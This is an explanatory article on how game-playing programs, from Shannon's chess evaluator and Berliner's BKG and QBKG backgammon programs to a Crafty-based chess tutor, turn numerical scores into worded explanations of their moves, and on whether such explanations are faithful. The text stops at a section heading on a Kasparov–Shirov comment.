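# How Game-Playing Programs Can Explain Their Moves in Words

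## What has to be explained when a program chooses a move?

Programs can play board games such as chess, backgammon, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and draughts, and the best chess programs play far beyond human strength. Since the early 1980s, researchers have also tried to make game-playing programs explain in ordinary words why one move is better than another. This is difficult because the programs choose moves by giving positions numerical scores for how good they are and playing the move with the best score. A person who asks for a reason wants to be told, for instance, that the other move would have lost a rook.

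### Scoring a position

A complete playing program, or engine, has two parts. The evaluator takes a position and returns a number. The search runs through possible continuations and passes the resulting positions to the evaluator.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described an evaluator that anyone who knows the rules can follow. It counts features, which are measurable properties of a position, and multiplies each by a weight that fixes how much it matters. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Every doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of pawn that are hard to defend) costs half a point, and every legal move a player has adds a tenth. The score is White's total minus Black's:

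score = m + 0.1 × v − 0.5 × p

Here m is White's lead in material, counted with the piece values above, v is how many more legal moves White has than Black, and p is how many more weak pawns White has than Black. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, but also three fewer legal moves and one more isolated pawn, the score is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = +1.2. Shannon also gave the king a value of 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. He offered 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates, and he warned that such chess principles hold only statistically, since any of them can fail in a particular position.

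Shannon's formula is a hand-built evaluator, in which a person chose the features and how to combine them. A neural evaluator uses a trained network instead. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, has relied solely on a neural evaluator since its developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. Both kinds take a position and return a number. A programmer can print each term of the hand-built sum and see how much the isolated pawn lowered the score, but none of the numbers inside the network has a label such as "isolated pawn".

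Chess engines give their scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). In many interfaces a plus score favors White, while in others, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes, it favors the side to move. Scores are now less closely tied to actual pawns. In version 15.1, Stockfish's developers redefined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

### Searching through continuations

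A score taken immediately after a move can be badly misleading. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, White captures and is a queen ahead until Black recaptures. Engines therefore look at the replies, the replies to the replies, and so on.

An invented position in which White has two moves, and Black has two replies to each, is enough to show the method. White can put a knight on the central square e5 or take a pawn on a7 with a rook.

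| White's move | Score right after it | Black's reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to e5 | +0.3 | Black castles | +0.6 |
| Knight to e5 | +0.3 | Black's queen attacks the knight | +0.4 |
| Rook takes pawn | +1.0 | Black castles | +1.2 |
| Rook takes pawn | +1.0 | Black cuts off the rook's retreat | −0.8 |

Black wants the lowest possible score, so Black will answer the knight move by attacking the knight with the queen, and the capture by trapping the rook. The knight move is therefore worth +0.4 to White and the capture −0.8, so White plays the knight move. This method, in which White chooses the highest score and Black the lowest, is called minimax, and it works for trees of any depth. The sequence of best moves for both sides, here the knight move followed by the queen's attack, is called the principal variation. The +0.4 that the engine displays is the evaluator's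 score for the position at the end of that sequence, not for the current position.

The choice depends on both the search and the evaluator. If the search stopped after White's own move, the capture would win by +1.0 to +0.3. If the full search ran but the evaluator had no penalty for a trapped rook, the last position in the table would score about +1.0, because White is still a pawn up, and the capture would again come out ahead. A complete explanation of the knight move has to mention both the line of play in which Black cuts off the rook and the feature that makes this line bad for White, the trapped rook.

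Real trees are much larger, and engines skip most of their branches. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 at a depth of 50 half-moves follows about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two engines built around large neural networks, replace minimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that look promising so far. With either method, the full record of one decision contains too many scored positions for anyone to read, so any usable explanation leaves out nearly all of them.

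### What a score leaves out

Engines usually output a principal variation and a numerical score. In *Automated Chess Tutor*, Sadikov, Možina and colleagues (2007) judged this output to be of little use to someone who wants to learn the ideas behind the moves. A score of −3 is easy to read because it amounts to a lost knight, but a score of −0.39, their example, matches no material a player can lose and gives a learner nothing to act on. They suggested a comment explaining that the player has two bishops and the safer king, but that two isolated pawns on the queenside and a strong enemy knight on d3 outweigh these advantages.

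Once an evaluator has added up its terms, the total no longer shows which terms produced it. With Shannon's weights, a score of −0.4 can come from White having one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5) and one more legal move (+0.1). It can also come from White having four fewer legal moves and no other difference, or from White having an extra pawn (+1.0), two more doubled pawns (−1.0) and four fewer legal moves (−0.4). These three positions call for quite different plans.

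Converting the score into a probability doesn't explain the move either. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses a formula from the chess site Lichess that converts −39 centipawns into a winning chance of about 46%. This is easier to understand but still gives no cause. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people find statistical statements unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. Strong players miss having explanations too. Cui and colleagues quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that humans can still disagree with engines "but we have lost the ability to explain why".

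### Why this move and not that one

Miller's survey also found that people rarely ask only why something happened, and usually ask why it happened rather than something else. The literature calls the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. An answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation. *Explainable AI* (2017) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton to argue that such questions have a practical advantage, because the explainer needs to know only the causes that differ between the two cases.

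For a weighted sum, the comparison is simple algebra. Let aᵢ be the value of feature i at the end of the variation that begins with the chosen move, bᵢ its value at the end of the variation that begins with the alternative, and wᵢ its weight. The difference between the two scores is the sum of wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) over all features, so every feature with the same value in both positions drops out. The remaining terms are points for the chosen move if positive and against it if negative. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, apply the same idea to engines with neural evaluators by looking for statements that become true after one move and not after the other.

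People who ask about a move seldom name the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so whoever explains the move has to choose it. "Why the knight move?" can mean "why not take the pawn?", "why that square?" or "why move the knight at all?", and each question needs a different answer. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but he had been asked why he robbed at all. In the paper's experiment, about 200 people, split into four groups, read 15 short scenes. One group chose what the person asking "why" had in mind, and the other three chose what might happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best matched the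 first group's choices, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what might happen next. On the first group's task, GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 scenes, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.

The natural move for an engine to compare with its best move is its own second-best. In their tests, Press and Golubev choose an alternative at least 75 centipawns worse than the best move and within 50 centipawns of the second-best. A learner is more likely to want a comparison with the move he or she would have played, which the engine may have pruned early. A comparison with the second-best move can then be accurate without answering the learner's question.

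### Four properties of one comment

Suppose a program plays the knight move from the table and displays this comment: "Knight to e5 is strong because no black pawn can drive the knight away." A reader can ask four separate questions about this comment.

Whether the comment is factually correct depends only on the board position, not on what the program computed. If Black has a pawn on f7 that can advance to f6 and attack the knight, the comment is false.

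Whether the comment is faithful depends on how the program chose its move. If the evaluator adds 0.3 for a knight that pawns cannot chase, removing that bonus lowers the knight move from +0.4 to +0.1, still far above the capture's −0.8. The comment is therefore an unfaithful answer to "why not take the pawn?", even if it is true, because the program rejected the capture over the trapped rook. If the program could also retreat the knight for a score of +0.2, the bonus would be the reason it preferred the original knight move to the retreat, and the same comment would faithfully explain that preference. A comment can also be faithful but false. If the programmer's rule checks for a black pawn on the d-file but not for the one on f7, the program wrongly awards the bonus and therefore prefers the knight move to the retreat. The comment then gives the real cause of the choice but describes the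 board incorrectly.

Fluency concerns the wording of an explanation. The raw output of the tutor by Sadikov and colleagues includes labels such as WHITE KNIGHTS CENTRALIZATION, which may be correct and faithful but are not phrases any teacher would say. By contrast, "The knight takes over the centre and sets Black problems" reads well but makes almost no definite claim.

The usefulness of an explanation depends on what the reader can do after reading it. Cui and colleagues measure this directly by giving a description to a player and scoring the positions that the player then reaches. They warn that a description can sound plausible but omit the detail that is crucial to the puzzle. Our knight comment could pass the other three tests and still not help a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a secure knight.

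Faithfulness is the property that readers most easily take for granted. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model" and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Good wording and correct facts make a comment more plausible but not more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. A grandmaster who approves of the knight comment has confirmed that it is good chess, but cannot see whether the program chose the move for that reason.

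An explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

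They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information, so no method could meet a strict standard. A graded standard suits game programs well, because a comment that names two features out of thirty is incomplete but can still be judged by how much of the difference between the moves those two features account for.

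### Faithful to what?

The word "faithful" needs an object, and the object changes with the way the explanation comes about.

In the simplest arrangement, the program takes the terms of its own evaluator's weighted sum and turns the largest differences into sentences, as the backgammon program QBKG did in 1982. Such an explanation is faithful if the terms it names are the ones that moved the score, which a programmer can check against the code. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a system is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it. The table shows one way an explanation can fail. If it compared the positions right after White's two moves, it would use real terms from the evaluator and list the extra pawn as an advantage of the capture, but omit the trapped rook.

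Very often an engine picks the move and a separate program, now usually a language model, writes the explanation. "Faithful" still means faithful to the engine's calculation, but the second program may receive only a score and a few variations from it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar arrangement, in which a text generator learns from explanations written by people, and note that it does not guarantee faithfulness. Press and Golubev are open about the limits of their measure, which tests how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones. They do not present it as a test of whether the idea reproduces the engine's reasoning. Cui and colleagues call their descriptions faithful in a different sense, meaning that a player who reads one can find the moves the engine intended. A description could fully meet that standard even if the reasons it gave for every move were invented.

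A language model can also choose the move itself and then explain it. There is no separate evaluator in this case, so a faithful explanation is one that reflects the computation inside the model that produced the move. The explanation is itself generated text and may not be a reliable report of how the model made its choice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such text can be fluent, coherent and persuasive without capturing the steps that influenced the output. Since nobody can observe those steps directly, researchers rely on indirect tests. One could, for example, remove the black pawn that the explanation mentions and see whether the model still picks the same move. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model.

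## How can a hand-built evaluator report its own reasons?

The features in a hand-built evaluator have names and their weights are in the code, so finding out why a move scored well doesn't require indirect tests. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the differences in feature values between two moves, each multiplied by the feature's weight, add up to exactly the difference between the moves' scores. The program can therefore list these weighted differences as its reasons.

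### An exact list of reasons

Shannon's formula, which counts material, legal moves and weak pawns, is enough to show this. In an invented position, White can make a quiet move or win a pawn, and the two variations end with these values (White minus Black):

| Feature | Weight | After the quiet move | After winning the pawn | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1.0 |
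| Legal moves | 0.1 | +4 | −3 | +0.7 |
| Weak pawns | −0.5 | −1 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Score | | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.2 |

The last column outlines a comment on the quiet move, which passes up a pawn but leaves White with sounder pawns and freer pieces. Deleting a row shows how much that reason mattered. Without the row for legal moves, the quiet move still scores 0.5 higher than the alternative. Without the row for weak pawns, it scores 0.3 lower, so pawn structure was needed for the choice and mobility only widened the margin.

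Named features let a hand-built evaluator report its reasons, but few early game programs kept them in a form that another program could read. Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, a thesis proposal about justifying choices to users, distinguished explicit models of choice from implicit ones. In an explicit model, the factors behind a choice appear as separate items that correspond to things in the subject, and a theory of choice governs how they combine. Klein classed most evaluation functions in game-playing programs as implicit because the basis for their choices was hidden in the code. A program plays just as well when its weighted sum is one long line of arithmetic as when the parts are labeled, but without labels an explainer can't identify the factors behind a move.

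### The six terms behind a backgammon move

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, published a list of this kind for a real move before his backgammon program, BKG, could write one itself. Backgammon is a dice game in which two players move 15 men each in opposite directions around 24 points, and the first to take all their men off the board wins. Two or more men on a point block the opponent. A man alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it "hits" it and sends it back to start again.

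Backgammon suits the purpose because of the dice. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so a search soon becomes unmanageable. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) explains that BKG did essentially no searching. The program compared the positions right after each move, so an explanation based on them does not leave out a later line of play.

In July 1979 BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7–1 in an exhibition match, although Berliner's own analysis found that Villa was the better player and that the program had somewhat better dice. In the final game BKG, playing Black, had to play a 5 and a 1. None of the watching experts found the move it chose, which broke up part of its own blockade in order to attack a White man that was still far from home. BKG gave this move 687 points and gave 672 to one of the moves the experts mentioned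 most. Berliner (1980), in *Making Judgments*, listed the six terms on which the two moves differed:

| Term | BKG's move | The experts' move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the White man | 177 | 131 | +46 |
| Black's home board | 96 | 110 | −14 |
| Attack | 37 | 21 | +16 |
| Defensive situation | 246 | 260 | −14 |
| Long-term position | −2 | 11 | −13 |
| Safety of Black's men | −12 | −4 | −8 |

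These figures already include the weights and leave out the terms on which the moves agree, which are worth about 145 points. Berliner summarized the remaining differences by saying that better containment and a better attack mattered more than the weaker home board, the temporary slowing of White, the long-term weakness and the danger to the men. His six differences add up to 13, but the two totals differ by 15, and he doesn't account for the other two points. Readers can always check an additive explanation by doing this sum, but most other kinds of explanation don't allow such a check.

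The last column shows that BKG lost only 8 points for leaving its men exposed, but not why the penalty was so small. According to Berliner, the danger was small because Black had already set up a backgame, a defensive formation deep in White's territory from which Black hopes to hit a man later on. Without the backgame, the safety term would have outweighed the attack, and BKG would not have left two blots in its home board. The backgame lowers the weight on safety for both moves alike, so subtracting one move's scores from the other's doesn't reveal its effect.

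### Weights that depend on the situation

Shannon's weights are constants. BKG's evaluation also began as a single sum of backgammon features with constant weights, according to Berliner's early account, *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG*. Constant weights turned out to be too crude. *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) gives the example of deliberately exposing a man on a point that the player hopes to secure on the next turn. This is worth the risk early on, becomes less so as the opponent's position improves, may be right again in a desperate situation, and has no meaning once the two sides have passed each other.

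Berliner's first remedy was to sort positions into classes and give each its own formula. Play improved, but the borders between classes caused a new kind of mistake. BKG would stay in one class because crossing into the next looked bad, and then have to cross later in worse circumstances. *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (Berliner, 1979) gives a chess example. Suppose an evaluator rewards a king in the corner until the endgame and a king in the center from then on, with the endgame defined as starting when the material on the board falls below a fixed amount. A program with its king in the corner may then refuse exchanges just to delay the endgame, although it is coming anyway. Berliner called this the blemish effect. A faithful explanation of such a refusal would be that the exchange turns a well-placed king into a badly placed one, and any chess player who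 read it would see that something was wrong with the program.

The lasting remedy was to let the weights themselves change gradually with the situation. The evaluator became

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

where each F measures some feature of the position and each A is an application coefficient, a number for how much that feature matters at present. In chess, one such coefficient is the stage of the game, judged by the material left and by how many pieces are still near their starting squares. Others are how far ahead the winning side is and how easily it could convert its lead. Berliner found that a game has many dozens of useful features but only about six application coefficients or fewer.

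He wanted these coefficients to be steady so that the program would play better. If a program can change a weight sharply with a single move, it may pursue an extreme value of one term at the expense of everything else. So he either chose quantities that barely change over a few moves or froze the coefficients, which meant that the program computed each value once, in the current position, and used it for every move under consideration. Freezing also helps with explanation, because the weights are then the same on both sides of the subtraction and the list of differences is exact, as it was for Shannon. However, it makes the evaluator miss some real changes in the situation. When the coefficients change slowly instead, the list is a good approximation.

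The new design improved the program's play. On a set of problems from *Better Backgammon*, a textbook by Tim Holland, the last version without application coefficients, whose sum is the easiest to explain, scored 45%, and the later version scored 66%. Berliner estimated that the newer versions contained only 15–20% more backgammon knowledge, which he thought could not account for the gain.

### Why QBKG kept continuous scores

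By 1980 Berliner was changing BKG so that it could interpret its own functions and explain its moves. He hoped it would eventually also sort its failures by type and repair the functions that caused them. The result was QBKG, which *The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes as a program that produces critical analyses of possible moves from a continuous form of knowledge.

Many reasoning programs of the time stored knowledge as rules that either apply or don't. Berliner had already illustrated the problem with a simple example. Under one rule, people with more friends are happier, and under another, people with more money are happier. John has 25 friends and $500, while Fred has 20 friends and $20,000. The rules contradict each other, although most people who accepted both would say that Fred is happier. A weighted sum resolves the conflict because it takes into account how many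 more friends John has and how much more money Fred has.

In *Candidate Evaluation*, a thesis on programs that rate options, Mitri (1992) describes Berliner and Ackley's case against all-or-none knowledge. They called it fragile because, in a rule-based medical program, one wrong test result can keep the relevant rule from applying, and the program may then never reach the right diagnosis. They also objected that a value in the gray area between two categories has to be put into one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and the error carries through to the decision. Mitri agrees about boundaries but thinks the argument about fragility is misdirected. He argues that a scoring system is protected from one bad input because other terms can make up for it, and that this would work just as well with coarse categories.

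Mitri thinks all-or-none knowledge is better for explanation. He compares QBKG with Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which used signature tables. Such a table holds a score for every combination of a few coarse feature values, so a person can look up which combination produced the score. Mitri adds that QBKG doesn't seem to represent specific interactions between features as these tables can. This is only partly fair, because an application coefficient multiplies a feature, and a product of two quantities is an interaction. But it is a restricted kind of interaction, and it can easily disappear from a list of differences, as the exposed men in the match against Villa show.

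Berliner and Ackley wanted to keep the playing strength of continuous scores and explain moves as easily as categories allow. Their program therefore chose its move using the full numbers, and only then sorted score differences into categories for the comment. If a value falls near a category boundary, the comment may use a slightly wrong word, but the choice of move isn't affected.

### Finding the differences worth mentioning

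QBKG arranges its knowledge as a tree. The bottom level contains primitives, which the program computes from the board. Concepts combine the values below them, each multiplied by its application coefficient, and collections group related concepts. The value at the top is the score.

Even a simple concept can involve a lot of calculation. The 1977 BKG first measured a blockade by squaring the number of blocked points in a row. Berliner then replaced this with a table that covered every pattern of up to seven blocking points within 12 spaces of a man. The table gave the number of dice rolls, out of 36, that the man could legally play, and the blockade's strength was 36 minus that number. A comment about "better containment" leaves out this calculation, and many readers will picture a longer row of blocked points, which is the cruder measure that Berliner discarded.

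To compare two moves, QBKG starts at the top of the tree and works down. If only one of the branches below shows a significant difference, the program follows that branch and checks again. It stops when it finds more than one significant difference, and gives those differences as the reasons in its comment. Suppose two moves differ only in the positional branch, and within it they differ in both the blockade and the home board. "Better positionally" would be true but vague. By going one level further down, the program can contrast the two differences in its comment. It always looks inside collections, because a player learns very little from a group's name about what has changed.

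All this requires a threshold for a "significant" change at every level. Berliner and Ackley set one at the top and calculate the others from it. In their example, a difference of +10 in the overall score is significant, and a concept feeds into that score with a coefficient of 3. The concept's threshold is therefore 10/3, since a change of that size moves the score by 10. If a primitive in turn feeds into the concept with a coefficient of 2, a figure added here for illustration, its threshold is 10/6. In general, an item's threshold is the top threshold divided by the product of the coefficients on the path from the item to the overall score.

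This makes the comments depend on the situation without extra rules. If the coefficient in the example fell from 3 to 0.5, the concept would have to change by 20 before QBKG mentioned it. QBKG can therefore mention a raw difference in one game and omit the same difference in another because it mattered less to the choice of move.

The program then needs a word for the size of each difference. QBKG has six grades, from "not significantly" to "vastly". The grades make a comment readable but omit most of the numerical detail. In Berliner's table, −14, −14 and −13 would almost certainly receive the same word, and a reader could not add up the words to check whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks.

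Berliner and Ackley obtained the threshold at the top of the tree from heuristics that they do not explain, though all the other thresholds depend on it. Doubling it would double every other threshold and make the comments shorter and blunter. Later programs set or learned such thresholds with the help of expert players.

### What the comments covered and missed

One of the demonstrations uses a position from Holland's textbook in which the player to move has rolled a 6 and a 1. QBKG compares two ways of playing the roll and comments on the differences it finds. The comment omits an added risk of being hit. Backgammon players look for that risk almost by reflex, and BKG had calculated it in detail since its early days. In 1977 the calculation filled about seven pages of code and was by far the most sophisticated part of the program.

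Thresholds can easily produce omissions of this sort, as Berliner's table from the match with Villa shows. Suppose a program reported every difference of at least 15 points. It would mention containment (+46) and attack (+16) but none of the four drawbacks, because each is under 15 points, even though together they total 49, more than the largest advantage. Both reported statements would be true and would name real causes of the choice. But a reader would infer a lead of 62 points, when the listed terms leave a lead of only 13.

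A tree can help here, depending on how its designer has grouped the terms. If the home board, the defensive situation and the long-term position were in one group, their combined difference would be −41 and the comment would have to mention it. If each were attached directly to the top of the tree, the comment would leave out all three. The grouping therefore partly determines the stated reasons, even though it doesn't affect the choice of move.

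Berliner and Ackley reported that QBKG gave cogent commentary on about 70% of positions, a respectable figure for 1982, especially since the positions were selected at random. The figure measures whether the comments made sense as backgammon, not how much of the margin between two moves the stated reasons accounted for. For a program of this type, someone could compute that share for every comment.

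QBKG failed on moves that start a race, where the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit or block. The likely cause is that Berliner had, from early on, given BKG a separate evaluation for races, because blockades and exposed men don't matter in them. In the 1977 version, the race formula awarded 200 points for having all one's men in the home board and rewarded efficient placement of the others. If one move starts a race and another doesn't, the evaluations of the two resulting positions have hardly any terms in common to subtract.

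Berliner had earlier suggested comparing positions that fall under different formulas by converting everything into a probability of winning. In one worked example, a player can run with one man or advance two others that are already further ahead. Running wins with a probability of 0.48 and advancing the two men with 0.57. These numbers are enough to pick the move, but as an explanation they have the weakness that Miller found in bare statistics. The calculation behind them does contain a proper reason. Running leaves a blot that 16 of the opponent's 36 rolls will hit, and a player who is hit there has almost no chance left. The hit would come on the next turn, so no feature-by-feature comparison of the two positions would list it.

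### When the weights change between two moves

So far the weights have been the same, or nearly the same, for both moves. An invented example, not from QBKG, shows what happens when they differ. Suppose the blockade has a value of 6 and a weight of 2 after the alternative move, and a value of 5 and a weight of 3 after the chosen move.

Alternative: 2 × 6 = 12

Chosen move: 3 × 5 = 15

The blockade has become weaker, but its contribution to the score has gone up by 3. A program that reads only the contributions will report the blockade as an advantage of the chosen move, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the blockade got stronger. If the program compares the blockade values instead, it will list the blockade as a drawback and leave the 3-point gain unexplained.

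It is possible to separate the two effects. Write A and F for the coefficient and the value after the chosen move, and A′ and F′ for those after the alternative. Then

AF − A′F′ = ½(A + A′)(F − F′) + ½(F + F′)(A − A′)

In the example, the change in the blockade contributes 2.5 × (−1) = −2.5 and the change in its importance contributes 5.5 × 1 = +5.5, for a total of +3. An honest comment would be, "This move weakens the blockade slightly, but the blockade now matters more." A better comment would also explain why the blockade matters more, perhaps because an enemy man now has to get past it.

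The figures −2.5 and +5.5 look more precise than they are. Starting from the alternative, changing the blockade first has an effect of 2 × (−1) = −2, and then changing the coefficient adds 5 × 1 = +5. In the opposite order, the coefficient contributes 6 × 1 = +6 and the blockade 3 × (−1) = −3. The formula averages the two orders. The evaluator provides no basis for choosing one order over the other, so the exact split is a convention. The signs are more dependable, because as long as the coefficients and values are all positive, every order gives a minus for the weaker blockade and a plus for its greater importance. A comment in words can safely report these directions, but percentages would overstate the precision. Averaging over orders in the same way for many features produces Shapley values, which researchers have since applied to neural evaluators.

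The thresholds have the same problem. If +10 is the significant difference at the top, the threshold for the blockade is 10/3 when the program uses the coefficient after the chosen move and 5 when it uses the one after the alternative. A difference of 4 would be worth mentioning only in the first case.

The size of this problem depends on the design. Freezing the coefficients removes it, and using slowly changing ones, as Berliner preferred, keeps it small for most moves. It was sometimes larger in the 1977 version of BKG, which divided the expected loss from hits by a number that depended on who was ahead in the race, and recalculated that number after every move. Hitting an enemy man sets the opponent back many spaces at once, so it changes both the player's own risks and how heavily the program weighs them.

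A changed coefficient also usually affects more than one feature, because there are dozens of features and only a handful of coefficients. A move that brings the endgame closer therefore changes the importance of many features at once. If the program splits each product separately, it divides this single cause into many small items, any of which might fall below the threshold. It is more useful to state the cause once, as in "The exchange brings the endgame closer, and in the endgame White's king is better placed."

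### The same subtraction in programs that learn

The additive difference was later used beyond hand-written backgammon formulas, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program chooses an action by estimating the total future reward for each one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues divide the reward into types with understandable names and have the program learn a separate estimate for each. For a simulated spacecraft landing, the types include penalties for using fuel and for crashing, and a bonus for landing safely. The estimates add up to the total, so the difference between two actions is again a list of named advantages and drawbacks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine this decomposition with other explanation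 methods.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also offer a way to shorten the list without a fixed threshold. They add up all the drawbacks of the chosen action, then take its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. To these they add the smallest set of drawbacks that shows why each selected advantage was necessary. In the chess example with the quiet move, the drawback is the pawn, worth 1.0, and the sounder pawn structure, worth 1.5, is enough to outweigh it. The short explanation therefore includes only these two items and leaves out mobility.

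For BKG's move against Villa, the same procedure gives a very different result. The drawbacks total 49, so containment, at 46 points, does not outweigh them, and the explanation must also include the attack. To show that the attack was necessary, the explanation must list drawbacks totaling more than 46, which takes all four. The shortest sufficient explanation therefore contains all six terms. A threshold of 15 would have cut the list to two terms and made a close decision look easy. The longer list correctly shows that the move was a delicate compromise and that no single feature settled it.

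A complete list can still mislead if its entries are wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested several learning methods on a small grid with cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the game. With a method called HRA, the program stopped on the square directly below the main treasure and moved into the wall until time ran out. Its separate estimates for each type of reward revealed why. HRA trains each estimate as if the program would pursue only that type of reward from then on, so the estimates for gold and treasure credited the useless move with rewards that the program could still collect but never did. Listing these estimates explained the move faithfully, because the program did choose by their sum, but the predictions were false. Juozapaitis and colleagues replaced HRA with a method that trains every estimate on the actions the program as a whole would take.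 They proved that this method converges to the correct value for each type of reward when the program stores its estimates in a table.

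## How can an explanation take account of the moves that follow?

QBKG could explain a move by comparing the position right after it with the position right after the alternative. In chess, this comparison can miss the decisive reason, as the trapped rook showed, because the engine's score comes from the end of the principal variation. If a program describes that final position instead, many of the changes it reports come from later moves, including the opponent's, and the reader has to trust that both sides would play that way.

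### Exact rules for simple endgames

Two projects in the 1990s kept the problem manageable by covering only endgames simple enough for people to write exact rules for them. Seidel (1994), in *Self-Annotating Elementary Endgames*, presented programs that play with a king and rook, or in some positions a king and two bishops, against a lone king. According to Sadikov and colleagues, the program works out what the lone king threatens, generates actions that could make progress, and discards every move that doesn't stop the threats. It then names the threats and actions it found in its comment. The program can therefore explain that a move saves the rook from the lone king, even though the capture never happens.

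The same rules produce the move and the comment, so the comment gives the program's real reason. The drawback is that someone has to enter a lot of chess theory by hand. Part of the two-bishop ending alone needed six types of move.

For endgames of up to four pieces, Heinz Herbeck and Wilhelm Barth combined rules with search. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endspiel* page, each rule in Barth's program gives a range of results guaranteed to contain the true one. In endings with a king and a pawn on each side, for example, one rule guarantees White at least a draw if the white king can definitely stop the black pawn. If another rule guaranteed Black at least a draw in the same position, the two rules would together prove a draw. The program uses search to find the result when the rules leave more than one possible.

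To explain a result, the program follows the principal variation until it reaches a position where a rule gives the outcome or a limit on it, then shows that rule to the user. A typical rule is that White wins because the white pawn promotes first and gives check. The program could do the same for alternative variations to show why a different reply would have failed. Sadikov and colleagues thought these annotations quite good, but pointed out that no such exact rules exist for more complex endgames, let alone for the middlegame.

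### The annotation award

The journal of the International Computer Chess Association ran an annual competition for the best program at annotating whole games. Sadikov and colleagues recount its short history. Chessmaster 4000 won the first award, for 1993, with prose on practically every move, most of it very simple. Jeff Mallet's Innovation won the next year as the only entrant. It made interesting comments but had a fairly weak engine. Versions of Fritz won the remaining awards. Fritz analyzed well, chose sensible moments to comment and pointed out tactical traps that the players had avoided, but it wrote little prose and did not explain quiet positional advantages.

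In the mid-1990s two of the judges, David Levy and Tony Marsland, expected that if progress continued at the same rate, there would be very useful annotation programs for players of every strength by the end of the century. But when Sadikov and colleagues presented their own program in 2006, no program had entered since the version of Fritz that won in 1998. Commercial programs accumulated a lot of ready-made text. In *chess annotating/explaining software*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, a member of the team behind Chessmaster 9000 (2002) made a very rough count of its comments on games and openings and found well over 10,000 text strings, all with recorded audio. A program with that much text still needs a method for deciding which sentences apply to a move.

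### Comparing the two ends of a variation

The Automated Chess Tutor by Sadikov and colleagues takes its reasons from the evaluator of Crafty, a strong free engine by Robert Hyatt. Crafty's evaluator was hand-built and computed a weighted sum of features. The tutor asks Crafty for the principal variation that begins with the move in question, and then compares each feature at the start of that variation with the same feature at the end:

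dᵢ = wᵢ(eᵢ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the value of feature i at the start, eᵢ is its value at the end, and wᵢ is its weight. The differences for all the features form the vector of differences. A positive difference is a change in White's favor, and a negative one is a change in Black's.

Both positions have to be quiet, meaning that neither side is in the middle of an exchange or another tactical sequence. Otherwise the tutor could report a capture as an achievement just before the opponent recaptures.

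The tutor then turns every entry into a phrase. It describes changes that favor the player as things the move "aims to" do, and changes that favor the opponent as things it "allows the opponent to" do. The same rule covers the loss of an enemy advantage. If Black loses the bishop pair, White's score goes up, and the raw comment lists eliminating the pair as one of White's aims.

About 25 rules written by chess experts then refine this raw comment. Some delete pairs of entries that cancel out because they are worth about the same, such as each side getting a rook on an open file. Others depend on context. For example, Crafty penalizes a bishop when its side's pawns stand on squares of its color. The penalty shrinks when the pawns move off those squares, but it also disappears when the bishop leaves the board. In the second case, "improve Bishop plus Pawns with respect to color" would make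 no sense, so a rule replaces it with a comment that the player has exchanged a bad bishop.

The remaining rules combine several features into one idea. One adds up the scores for the position and mobility of Black's bishops, their effect on the center and on king safety, and the bonus for having both. If the total favors Black by at least 65 points, the tutor comments that Black has an active bishop pair. The experts chose such thresholds themselves, and Sadikov and colleagues suggested that machine learning might tune them later.

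### The comment on Kasparov–Shirov

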